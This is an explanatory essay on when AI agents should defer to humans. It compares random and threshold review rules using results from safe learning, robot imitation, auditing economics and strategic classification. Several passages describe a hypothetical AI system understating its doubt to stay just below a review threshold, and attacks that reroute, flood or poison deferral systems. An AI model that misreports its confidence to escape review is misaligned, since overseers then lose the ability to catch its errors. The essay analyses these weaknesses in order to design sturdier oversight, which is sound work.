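*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces models of the whole world with a measure of how similar two situations are. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, so that regret, the difference between the two, approaches zero. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero.

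They first prove that, in general, an agent cannot both ask rarely and avoid catastrophe. In their example, a line is divided into many short sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. An agent that rarely asks has no answers from most sections, so it has to guess there and is often wrong. Even if each wrong guess adds only a little risk, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, while the mentor never would.

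Their positive result needs two main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes.
- Advice carries over to similar cases. Using the mentor's action from case x′ in case x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.

The algorithm asks the mentor both at random and by a deterministic rule. On every step, it asks with a fixed probability p, and if it does, it reduces the weight of candidate policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. When it does not ask at random, it draws a candidate policy according to these weights. The deterministic rule finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the action that the agent now proposes, and the agent asks if that case is farther away than a fixed distance.

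The random requests limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance trigger limits how much harm each disagreement can do. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents whose actions determine their later situations, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. Over T steps, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. The number of requests grows at the same rate. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only environments with a finite number of situations.

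In this version, the agent chooses its action before it sees the answer to a random request. If the case is familiar, it carries out that action even when the mentor disagrees. Only a request from the distance trigger can change what the agent does on the same step, so random requests cannot prevent an immediate mistake.

Randomly timed questions are useful for learning because their timing does not depend on the case. The proof applies inverse-probability weighting to the answers, and this method works even against an opponent who picks each case after seeing everything so far. If the agent asked on a fixed timetable, the opponent could put easy cases on the scheduled steps.

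Neither algorithm is practical yet. With a million steps, the settings used in the proofs give these chances of a random request on each step:

| Dimensions | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

Real situations usually take more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data, rather than learning only from requests, could considerably reduce the number of requests. The algorithm also needs exact distances between cases, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

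### Random control and threshold gates in robot learning

Researchers who trained robots by imitation had already tried both random and threshold rules. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, lets the learner control the robot during training so that it encounters the situations its own mistakes lead to. At each step, the method randomly picks the expert or the learner to control the robot, and it lowers the expert's probability over the training rounds. The expert gives the correct action for every situation the robot reaches, and the learner trains on all the answers so far.

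The coin flip in DAgger determines whether the human or the learner acts. It does not affect whether the human has to answer. Choosing at random produces varied training data, but the learner may be in control at a dangerous moment. SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, instead predicts how far the learner's action will be from the expert's and calls the expert if the predicted error exceeds a threshold.

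With a single threshold, control can pass quickly back and forth between the agent and the human. Suppose the predicted errors on ten steps are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the human takes over three times, for one step each. LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, gives control back only when the error falls below a second, lower threshold. If that threshold is 0.2, the human takes over once and stays for six steps. Cohen and colleagues report that the method needed more answers in total but fewer separate periods of help. Which rule takes less of a person's time therefore depends on whether that time goes mostly into answering or into switching tasks.

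Other gates use different warning signs. Menda and colleagues trained several imitators and gave the expert control when the imitators disagreed enough, which made the learner more robust. ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the risk of failing the task is high, and it sets its thresholds to match a target ask rate.

In the experiments that Cohen and colleagues review, risk-based requests saved labels with limited losses. But all the experiments took place in environments that restart, where a robot that crashes can try again, so they are weak evidence about permanent mistakes.

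Cohen and colleagues' imitator never restarts, and its chance of asking depends on how much its models of the human differ. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives that action, and it asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the human turns left and a 30% chance that the human turns right, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator turns left with probability 40%, turns right with probability 30% and asks with probability 30%.

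If each model predicts a single action with certainty, this rule becomes deterministic. The imitator asks when the models disagree and acts when they agree. Otherwise, the rule is random only because the human's behavior may vary.

As long as the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, the imitator is no more likely to take any given action by itself than the human would be in the same situation. If the human would never take an action, the imitator has no chance of taking it, even when it does not ask.

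Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves for good if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes using the same kind of imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent, so that it avoids actions the human might never take.

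The more recent *ReDAct* (2026) applies a threshold gate to language-model agents. A small model chooses the agent's actions and passes the decision to a larger, more expensive model when its uncertainty is high. The most informative signals measured uncertainty about the action itself. The agent asks another model rather than a person, but it does face changes it cannot reverse.

### What if the draw fails just before a disaster?

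The main objection to randomized rules when a mistake cannot be undone is that the agent may fail to ask at the one moment when it matters. This objection is decisive against a purely random rule. An agent that asks on a random 5% of steps acts without asking at 95% of dangerous moments. Even if it had a 90% chance of asking at each step, it would have only a 12% chance of asking at every one of 20 dangerous moments.

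The objection is much weaker against the mentor-asking agents described above, because their random requests can only add to other protections. When the draw comes up "don't ask", they still follow a cautious plan, obey a fixed trigger or limit themselves to actions the human might take.

A threshold rule can also fail to trigger a request just before a disaster if the score gives no warning. Random requests then offer some protection, depending on how often similar situations come up harmlessly first. If a robot asks at random 5% of the time and crosses the same kind of icy patch 50 times before a crossing becomes fatal, it has a 92% chance of having asked at least once. If the first crossing is fatal, the chance is only 5%.

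An operator can require the agent to ask before every clearly irreversible action, without relying on either the score or the random draw. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice of when to defer as an optimal-stopping problem. Waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but help is most useful before the agent commits to an action. If wrongly deleting a database is 10,000 times as bad as making a request, then under Chow's rule the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.01%. Confirming that the chance is below that level would take about 30,000 reviewed deletions with no errors. Until then, it is safer to ask before every deletion.

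Random handovers carry their own risk, because the mentor takes over a situation that someone else created. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their guarantee depends on mentors staying safe even then. A driver suddenly handed the wheel halfway through a bend may do worse than the car would have. Random requests for advice alone avoid this problem. An operator who needs longer periods of human control can start them while the car is parked.

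## Can an agent that benefits from avoiding review exploit a known rule?

An agent can exploit a threshold rule if it knows the threshold and can influence its own score, because it can avoid review by keeping the score just below the threshold. Random checks remove this safe range, but they deter violations only if the agent expects to lose enough when a reviewer catches one.

### Staying just below the threshold

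Suppose a vendor's AI system approves refunds, and the vendor earns a fee for each case the system closes without human help. The system reports its own chance of error, and a person reviews the case if the reported chance exceeds 5%. For a doubtful refund, an honest report would be 30%. If the system reports 4% instead, it closes the case and the vendor earns the fee. The system can do this for every doubtful refund, so reviewers may never see one.

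Keeping the threshold secret gives only temporary protection. If the agent finds out which cases went to a person, it can try different scores and halve the range of possible thresholds each time. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1, ten cases narrow it to a range about 0.001 wide.

A threshold is much harder to exploit if the agent has no control over the score. The operator could base the score on the size of the refund, for example, or on an estimate from a separate model that uses only bank records. Outsiders might still manipulate those inputs.

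### How much random review is enough?

Let g be the agent's gain from a violation that nobody detects and L its loss if a reviewer catches it, both compared with behaving honestly. If a reviewer checks the case with probability p and always recognizes a violation, the expected payoff from a violation is

(1 − p)·g − p·L.

This is zero or less, so that the violation does not pay, when

p ≥ g/(g + L).

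In the refund example, suppose the fee is $2 and the contract charges the vendor $38 for each improper approval that a reviewer finds. The review probability must then be at least 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. Flat random review in the running example, which covers 500 of 10,000 cases, just meets this minimum. At 4%, the vendor would gain an average of 40 cents per violation, so it would profit from committing one at every opportunity. Under a pure threshold rule, cases below the threshold are never reviewed, so no penalty is large enough to deter violations there.

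| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Lowest review probability that deters |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

If reviewers recognize only a share d of the violations they check, the required probability of review rises to g/(d(g + L)). If d is one half, the refund operator needs to review 10% of cases. The probability must also be high enough given everything the agent knows when it acts. If reviewers check 10% of daytime refunds and none at night, the average may be 5%, but nothing deters a violation at night.

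### Costly state verification

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as costly state verification, in which one party has private information and another can check it only at a cost. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor and a firm whose return only the firm knows. If audits follow a deterministic rule, the best contract has a threshold. If the firm declares a return below the threshold, an auditor checks and the firm pays less. Otherwise, the firm pays a fixed amount with no audit. Ordinary debt with bankruptcy works this way, as does an insurance policy with a deductible.

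Townsend's threshold resists manipulation because it triggers an audit of the claims a dishonest firm would want to make. Under a deferral threshold, however, an AI that wants to avoid review would claim high confidence, and nobody checks those claims. Townsend's threshold therefore does not support a rule under which people review only the cases where the AI reports doubt.

Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than deterministic ones. Suppose a firm earns $100 and owes $60 in a good year, and earns $40 and owes $20 in a bad one. If it has a good year but claims a bad one, it keeps $80 instead of $40, or nothing if an audit exposes the lie. Lying therefore either gains or loses the firm $40, so auditing half of all claims of a bad year is enough to deter it. Auditing the rest would waste money. If the firm dislikes risk, even fewer audits are enough. For example, if the value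 it places on money grows with the square root of the amount, auditing about 29% of these claims is enough.

The general argument, for two possible returns, starts from the best deterministic contract, in which every claim of a low return leads to an audit. Under that contract, a firm that lies does strictly worse than an honest one. The audit probability can therefore fall somewhat without making lying worthwhile, and each skipped audit saves its full cost. Townsend adds that if being left with nothing is bad enough, the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but not exactly zero, because then nothing would deter a lie.

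Rewarding honesty can further reduce the number of audits. In the example, the investor could charge $28 for an unaudited claim of a bad year but only $10 when an audit confirms the claim. A firm that lies and escapes an audit then gains $32 instead of $40, so the required audit probability falls from 50% to 44%. Honest firms in a bad year still pay $20 on average. In very general models of taxation, the best policy also audits some reports at random and rewards taxpayers found to be honest. A refund operator could do the same by lowering the fee for unreviewed cases and paying a bonus when a reviewer confirms the AI's report.

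### When announced checks work better

When there are too few reviewers to deter violations everywhere, announcing where they will look can be better. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares police who hide with police who publish their locations. Suppose drivers on a 100-mile road value speeding at $50 a mile, the fine is $200, and each officer can watch one mile.

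| Officers | Expected fine per mile if locations are secret | Miles without speeding if secret | Miles without speeding if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | $60 | 100 | 30 |

With 10 officers, drivers speed everywhere unless the police announce their locations. With 30, keeping the locations secret deters all speeding, and announcing them would lose most of that deterrence. The better policy changes at 25 officers, where the expected fine equals the value of speeding.

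An AI operator may be in the same position as the smaller police force. If deterrence requires a 20% chance of review but the operator can review only 5% of cases, uniform random checks deter nothing. A deterministic rule that people will review every refund in one category of 500 cases, such as the largest refunds, at least deters violations in that category if the operator announces it.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that the announced group can be arbitrary. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other 50 do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random from the whole population, 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check all brown-eyed people, who make up half of each type, only 25 people do. However temptation is distributed in the population,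 the police never need more than two groups with different chances of a check.

The method fails if people can switch groups. They can't change their eye color, but an AI that categorizes refunds itself could move a doubtful one out of the announced category.

Announced checks also reveal less than secret ones. Lazear points out that when auditors are scarce, secret tax audits deter nobody but raise more money than announced ones, because they catch cheats who then pay fines. Secret reviews that failed to deter an AI would similarly catch some violations and show how common they are. Announced reviews would find good behavior in the announced category and provide no information about the other categories.

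### Scheduled or surprise inspections?

An operator who inspects an AI agent from time to time, instead of case by case, also has to decide whether to publish the inspection dates. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator who inspects a firm's current quality, which depends partly on the firm's past effort. The firm's profits depend on its reputation. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, because fixed dates would weaken the firm's incentives right after each inspection. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little.

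When both aims matter, the best policy gives each firm a period with no inspections after it is inspected. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool, where each has a constant chance of inspection from then on.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that the answer depends on the task. In its model, an agent works on a project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. An inspection can reveal whether the agent has ever shirked, and the principal fires the agent if it fails the inspection.

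- If work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, shirking makes the project last longer. The agent will probably still be there at the next inspection, so fixed intervals are best.
- If work mainly prevents breakdowns, shirking may end the project before a distant inspection arrives. Random timing is best because an inspection could come at any moment.

The wrong kind of timing can multiply the cost of inspections without limit. But these results assume that inspections always detect past shirking. If they often miss it, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, which favors spacing them out. If inspections are unreliable enough, fixed intervals are best for both tasks.

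An AI that runs a payment system mainly has to avoid disasters, so these results favor surprise inspections if inspectors can reliably detect past violations. The operator should also keep a full log that the agent cannot alter. Without one, an inspection on a published date might test only how the agent behaves that day.

### A fixed limit with a right to request review

Some deterministic rules work well against a strategic agent. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a manager who knows how much spending a project deserves but always prefers to spend more than headquarters would. They find that if audits are cheap enough, the best deterministic audit rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager can spend freely up to a limit. If the need is far enough above the limit, the manager can request an audit and receive the amount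 headquarters considers right. Many companies have capital budgets like this, and many countries have similar deficit limits.

Suppose a refund agent can pay up to $200 without review and always prefers to pay $50 more than is right. For a customer who should get $300, it would like to pay $350. If it requests a review, the customer gets $300, which is closer to $350 than $200 is, so the agent gains by asking. It gains nothing by exaggerating, because the review reveals the right amount.

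A rule that sends refunds above a limit to a human is harder to exploit than a confidence threshold because it depends on the payment, which the operator can see. The operator must add up repeated refunds to the same customer, or the agent could split a large one. The agent still overpays within the limit, for example by giving $150 to a customer who should get $100, and nobody reviews those cases.

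When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only requests of intermediate size and leave the largest unaudited. But headquarters must then stick to spending decisions that it would later like to change. Halac and Yared show that if it can't commit to that, the threshold with an escape clause is optimal whenever any auditing is worthwhile.

### Audits in strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of how people change the information they give a classifier when they know how it works. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) models an agency that gives a benefit worth 1 to every applicant whose score passes a threshold. The score combines official records with the applicant's own answers. The agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a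 fine c. If an applicant is audited with probability p, the expected gain from a lie that gets them past the threshold is 1 − (1 + c)p, so they gain nothing on average by lying if p ≥ 1/(1 + c). This is the deterrence condition with g = 1 and L = c.

The best policy, which minimizes the largest gain from lying, is to audit all suspicious reports with the same probability, no matter how far they are above the threshold. A report is suspicious if it passes but someone with the same official records could have failed by telling the truth. The agency skips reports that must be true. With 500 audits and 5,000 suspicious reports, each suspicious report has a 10% chance of an audit, which deters lying if the fine is at least nine times the benefit.

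Equal probabilities are best because lies take no effort to tell and every successful lie brings the same benefit. If the agency audited some suspicious reports less often than others, applicants would choose the lies with the lowest risk. But identifying the suspicious reports is NP-hard in general, because it may require searching through every combination of answers.

An AI that wants to avoid review has a reason to overstate its confidence but no reason to fake doubt. Reviewing the cases where it reports doubt therefore corrects errors but does not deter the AI from exploiting the rule. Deterrence depends on reviewing cases where it reports high confidence, and these should all have the same chance of review if the AI's gain and loss are the same in each.

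When the gains differ, the probabilities should too. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, allow each report k to bring a different payment. To leave every false report worth the same amount u, the principal audits report k with probability

(payment − u)/penalty.

Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. With a $100 fee, a driver gains nothing on average from evading a $5 toll if the chance of detection is about 5%, or a $20 toll if it is about 17%. Larger penalties achieve the same effect with fewer audits.

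A fixed number of audits can fail to deter lying if many agents lie at once. In an example based on Das and colleagues' figures, half of 10,000 applicants deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An applicant who falsely claims 2 and is audited pays a penalty of 4, so lying is unprofitable when the audit probability exceeds 25%. Suppose the agency can run 2,000 audits. If everyone is honest, only 5,000 people claim the higher payment, and each has a 40% chance of an audit. If everyone claims it, the chance falls to 20% and lying is profitable. Either situation can persist because no applicant gains by changing their claim alone. Das and colleagues prove that with 2,500 audits or fewer in this case, no policy can rule out the situation where everyone claims the higher payment.

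This should concern operators who run thousands of copies of one AI model, because the copies are likely to respond to the same incentives in the same way. One protection is to fix the probability of reviewing each suspicious report, so that the number of reviews rises with the number of such reports. In this example, lying would never be profitable if the probability were 30%, so the agency would normally need only 1,500 audits. But it must be able to carry out 3,000 if everyone claims the higher payment.

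The right amount of auditing also depends on what honest options the agent has. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential (at a cost of 0.6), inflate reported income (0.3) or inflate reported assets (0.2). Being caught instead of accepted lowers the applicant's payoff by 2.

| Audit probability | Expected cost of inflating income | Expected cost of inflating assets | Applicant's best choice |
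|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Inflate assets |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | Earn the credential |

Their general condition requires p to be at least what an applicant saves by faking divided by what they lose by being caught instead of accepted. Here, a p of 15% for income and 20% for assets would be enough. If the lender audited only assets, the applicant would inflate income instead. With many possible kinds of faking and a fixed audit budget, choosing which to audit is NP-hard.

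If auditors sometimes accuse honest people, auditing more than is needed to deter faking does harm, because it leads to more false accusations without preventing any more faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a firm that is not harmed by false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while society is better off with milder penalties and more audits. Similarly, wrongly penalizing an AI for proper refunds may teach it to refuse them.

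### What counts as a penalty for an AI?

When the strategic agent is a vendor, the operator can write the penalty into the contract. An AI model has no money to lose, so the operator has to impose the penalty through training or restrictions on the model's use.

In training, a penalty is a lower reward. Training tends to make behavior more common if it earns a higher average reward, and a violation's average reward is (1 − p)g − pL. The deterrence condition therefore applies even if the model never thinks about being caught. Unlike tax authorities, the developer can also set g. If avoiding review brings the model no reward, even a small penalty and a low review probability are enough.

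Townsend's combination of very rare checks and very large penalties carries over less well, because a firm can read the penalty in its contract, while a model in training learns largely from the rewards it receives. Suppose a model commits the same violation 500 times and reviewers check 0.1% of cases. There is a 61% chance that they never catch it, in which case training has only rewarded the violation, however large the penalty L was meant to be. If reviewers check 5% of cases, that chance is negligible.

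After training, a penalty can affect a model's choices only if the model takes future consequences into account. An operator can suspend the model or send all its cases to a person for a month, but it is hard to measure how much either penalty matters to the model, and this may vary between models. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when agents have different amounts to lose, a single audit rate first deters those with the most to lose, and the best rate may not deter the others.

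### Does training teach a model to understate its doubts?

A model is likely to learn in training to understate its doubts if low reports earn more reward and nobody checks them. In the refund example, a report of 4% closes the case and a report of 30% leads to a review. If the developer rewards closed cases, training makes low reports more common, with or without any intent to deceive.

The developer can instead score each report against the outcome. Under a quadratic rule, the model loses (s − y)² points, where s is its stated chance of error and y is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the true chance is e, the expected loss is

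e(1 − e) + (s − e)²,

which is lowest when s = e. But if a person has to review a case to reveal the outcome, a low report also reduces the chance of being scored at all. Inverse-probability weighting, which here divides each score by the case's chance of review, removes this advantage. It requires every confident case to have some chance of review, so a pure threshold rule cannot use it.

An incentive to understate doubt remains if the review itself costs the model something. Let this cost be b points, and let p be the chance of review for cases at or below the 5% threshold. If the model reports 5% when the true chance e is higher, it loses an extra (e − 0.05)² points on average and saves b(1 − p). Honesty is at least as good when

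(e − 0.05)² ≥ b(1 − p).

With b = 0.01 and p = 5%, the model still gains by reporting 5% whenever the true chance is between 5% and about 15%. With b = 0.001, this range ends at about 8%, and with b = 0 it disappears. Large misstatements add much more to the expected loss than small ones. Reporting 5% for a high-risk case in the running example, which has a 50% chance of error, adds about 0.2 points. The remaining misstatements mostly affect cases just above the threshold, where review helps least.

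Models can also be overconfident for reasons unrelated to review. An operator could test whether the threshold is responsible by taking two random samples of similar cases and telling the model that its stated confidence will determine review in only one of them. If the model stated less doubt in that sample, that would suggest it is trying to avoid review. Another sign would be reports of doubt that cluster just below the threshold and shift when the operator announces a new threshold.

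### Can the agent predict the draw?

To be deterred, the agent must know that review is likely enough, but it doesn't need to know which cases people will review. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find no advantage in hiding the audit probability in their model, because an agent that underestimates it will respond only to the lower figure. The operator can therefore publish the probability and keep secret whether each case was selected for review until the agent has acted.

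The agent cannot predict the draw if the overseer uses a secure random number generator, but it can still learn from the schedule which cases will not be reviewed. If the operator selects exactly 500 cases during the day and the agent sees each review happen, it knows after the 500th that none of the remaining cases will be reviewed. Reviewing every twentieth case is worse, because after one review the agent knows that the next 19 cases will not be reviewed. Deciding at random, independently for each case, whether to review it prevents both problems, as does drawing all 500 at the end of the day, before any refund goes out.

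### Will the overseer keep paying for reviews?

Successful deterrence makes reviews look wasteful. If the refund operator reviews 5% of cases and this deters every violation, reviewers check 500 refunds a day and find no violations. A manager who needs to save money might cut the rate to 2%, and violations would be worthwhile again. Offering reviewers a bonus for each violation they find doesn't solve this, because they find none when deterrence works.

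Putting someone else in charge of the audits can help. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as if it could fully commit to its tax audits. It does this by delegating audit policy to a manager under a simple incentive scheme based only on publicly observable aggregate figures. The government could not achieve the same result by keeping control and committing to those figures directly. An AI operator could similarly give a separate team its own review budget and judge it by whether it completes the selected reviews. Software can also hold each selected refund until a person signs off, although it can't ensure that the person looks carefully.

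The operator must also be willing to impose the penalty. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, the principal fires the agent after one failed inspection, but a company whose AI handles 10,000 cases a day may not withdraw it over one bad refund. If the agent expects to lose 4 times its gain if caught, instead of 19 times, the required review rate rises from 5% to 20%, which is four times the review budget in the running example.

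## Can outsiders manipulate when the AI asks?

Outsiders who can change the inputs behind an AI's score can influence when it asks a human. In experiments, such attacks on deterministic rules have worked very well. Setting a minimum probability of asking gives some protection against people who want to avoid review, but none against people who want to cause too much of it.

In the refund system, several parties might have a reason to interfere:

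- A fraudster wants the AI to approve a false claim without showing it to a person.
- A saboteur wants to bury the reviewers in needless requests.
- Someone who plans fraud for later wants to influence which claims humans label, because the AI will learn from those labels.
- The company that runs the system may want the AI to seem unsure about certain customers, so that it can delay or refuse them without openly rejecting them.

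A strategic agent can avoid review by misreporting its own confidence, but outsiders have to work through the inputs.

### Sending a case to the wrong decision maker

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, study systems in which a router sends each case to the main model or to one of several experts. The router always picks the option with the highest score, so its rule is deterministic. An attacker makes small changes to the input, either to keep the case away from the best decision maker or to send it to a particular expert. That expert might be weak, or might be the attacker's partner and earn a fee for each case.

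The researchers also propose a defense called SARD, which trains the router to give nearly the same scores when an input changes slightly.

| Task and measure | Router | No attack | Attack away from the best decision maker | Worst attack toward one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (accuracy) | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Predicting house prices (error, lower is better) | Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
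| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Detecting objects (precision score) | Standard | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

The model and the experts give the same answers with and without the attack, so all of the damage comes from sending cases to the wrong place. SARD prevents most of this damage, but on image classification it lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody attacks. With these figures, SARD improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 15% of cases. An operator might still want it at a lower rate of attack, since attackers are likely to choose the cases where an error would do the most harm.

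These attacks assume a well-informed attacker, because the researchers calculate them from the router's own training objective. The experiments use no human experts. The image task uses simulated experts with a 94% chance of being right on their assigned categories, and the other tasks use neural networks. The experiments also don't test sending every case to the AI itself, which is the attack a fraudster would want most.

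*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to systems in which the model and the router are trained together. In these systems, an attack can change the AI's answer as well as the deferral decision.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

If the AI asks about every case with probability at least m, an attacker who can push a case's score below the threshold has at most a 1 − m chance of avoiding review on one attempt.

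But many attackers can try again. If each attempt gets a fresh draw, the chance that at least one of k attempts avoids review is

1 − mᵏ.

| Minimum ask probability | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

The running example's budget allows a minimum chance of asking of at most 5%, which does little to stop someone who needs a single success. It works better against someone who needs many. If a fraudster has to get 50 false claims through and the operator closes the account the first time a reviewer catches one, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Closing the account also prevents the fraudster from trying again after being caught, so the chance of getting one claim through stays at 95%.

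*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that add random noise to an image to make attacks harder. It calls the attacker's benefit from repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If such a classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. In the paper's experiment, accuracy fell as the attacker submitted the same image more often. Repetition made no difference when the classifier reused the same noise every time.

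An operator can apply this remedy to deferral by calculating each case's random number from a secret key and something the customer cannot change, such as the order number. A fraudster who resubmits a claim in different words then gets the same result.

Repeated attempts can defeat a score too. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for an MIT course, analyzes a US airport system that used secret profiles to select passengers for a closer search. Passengers could tell whether the system had selected them, so a group could make harmless trips until it found a member the system didn't select.

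They compare two ways of searching 8% of passengers closely. One picks everyone at random, and the other picks 6% by score and 2% at random. They assume that a close search catches 75% of attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. Random selection then catches

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%.

If the group sends someone whom the score never flags, the other system catches only

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%.

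In the simulations, the score-based system did worse than random selection for every distribution of scores tested, once the group required four trips without a flag before attacking. These distributions are guesses because the real scores were secret. A good score would still help against someone who cannot test the system first.

The better protection therefore depends on how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails. If attackers can test the system with harmless cases but get only one real attempt, fresh random draws are useful because earlier results don't help predict the next one. If they can repeat the real attempt with little to lose, the operator should draw once for each case and keep the result.

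### Flooding the reviewers

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies cascades, in which a cheap AI model answers first and a threshold rule passes the question to a stronger, more expensive model if the first one's confidence is low. The cascade defers to another model, not to a person. The attacker is a user who wants the stronger model's answers at the provider's expense. The user alters the image that accompanies a question so that the first model becomes less confident but the stronger model can still answer.

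The attacker needs access to the inner workings of the first model or a similar one, but does not need to know which confidence measure or threshold the provider uses, so keeping these secret offers little protection.

In tests with three sets of questions, the attack pushed the deferral rate close to 100% at most threshold settings, including many that would normally defer only a small share of questions. One cascade's accuracy on science questions rose from 75% to 87% when the threshold was set to defer 10% of questions. The attacker gets better answers, and the provider loses most of the savings the cascade was meant to bring. Three simple ways to clean up the images, such as compressing them, did not restore normal behavior. Liu and colleagues do not propose a new defense.

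A human reviewer might notice an altered image and report the sender, which a stronger model in a cascade does not do. But an operator cannot add reviewers as quickly as computing power. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, consider systems that answer only when a checking program can prove that small changes to the input would not alter the answer, and otherwise use a fallback, which may be a person. By adding 1% of malicious training data, the researchers reduced the share of inputs that pass this check by up to 95 percentage points. The attacker can trigger the failure at will, and existing defenses that the researchers adapted had little or no effect.

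Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 fake cases to the running example, all scoring higher than any real case. If the operator reviews the 500 highest-scoring cases, reviewers see only fakes and catch none of the 90 errors they would normally catch. A minimum ask probability does not help, because it can only add requests. Capping every case's chance of review at 50% does not help either, because about 500 of the fakes would still reach the reviewers.

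Randomizing can reduce the damage if the operator draws the 500 reviews from all the cases with high scores. That pool contains the 100 real high-risk cases and 1,000 fakes, so each case has a 45% chance of review, and reviewers catch about 23 errors.

A limit on requests from each sender works much better. If the operator reviews at most five cases per customer each day and the attacker controls ten accounts, the fakes take up only 50 reviews. The other 450 catch about 85 errors. The limit works only if accounts are hard to create in bulk. Cases over the limit must also wait for a later review, because if the AI decided them alone, a fraudster could use up the limit with decoys and then submit a false claim.

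A robust score is less useful against flooding, because an attacker can send reviewers many cases that really are difficult. It is more useful than a limit on requests against someone who disguises a false claim as an easy case. None of these experiments on routers, cascades and checking programs compares a threshold rule with a randomized one under the same attack, so the argument for a minimum ask probability depends on the arithmetic above.

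### Steering which examples humans label

When a system learns from the cases it asks about, an attacker can try to get harmful examples into its training data. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers that asked humans to label 10% of a pool of new images. The attacker altered 0.5% of the pool to contain a faint pattern that a model could learn to associate with one class. If the attack works, the model later assigns other images with that pattern to the same class. The humans' labels are all correct, so more careful labeling would not prevent the attack.

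The attacker also made the altered images look uncertain to the model, so that it would ask about them. This table gives the results on one dataset:

| How the system chose images to label | Share of altered images it chose | Later images with the pattern assigned to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 35.5% | 30.0% |
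| Most evenly spread probabilities | 89.4% | 43.7% |
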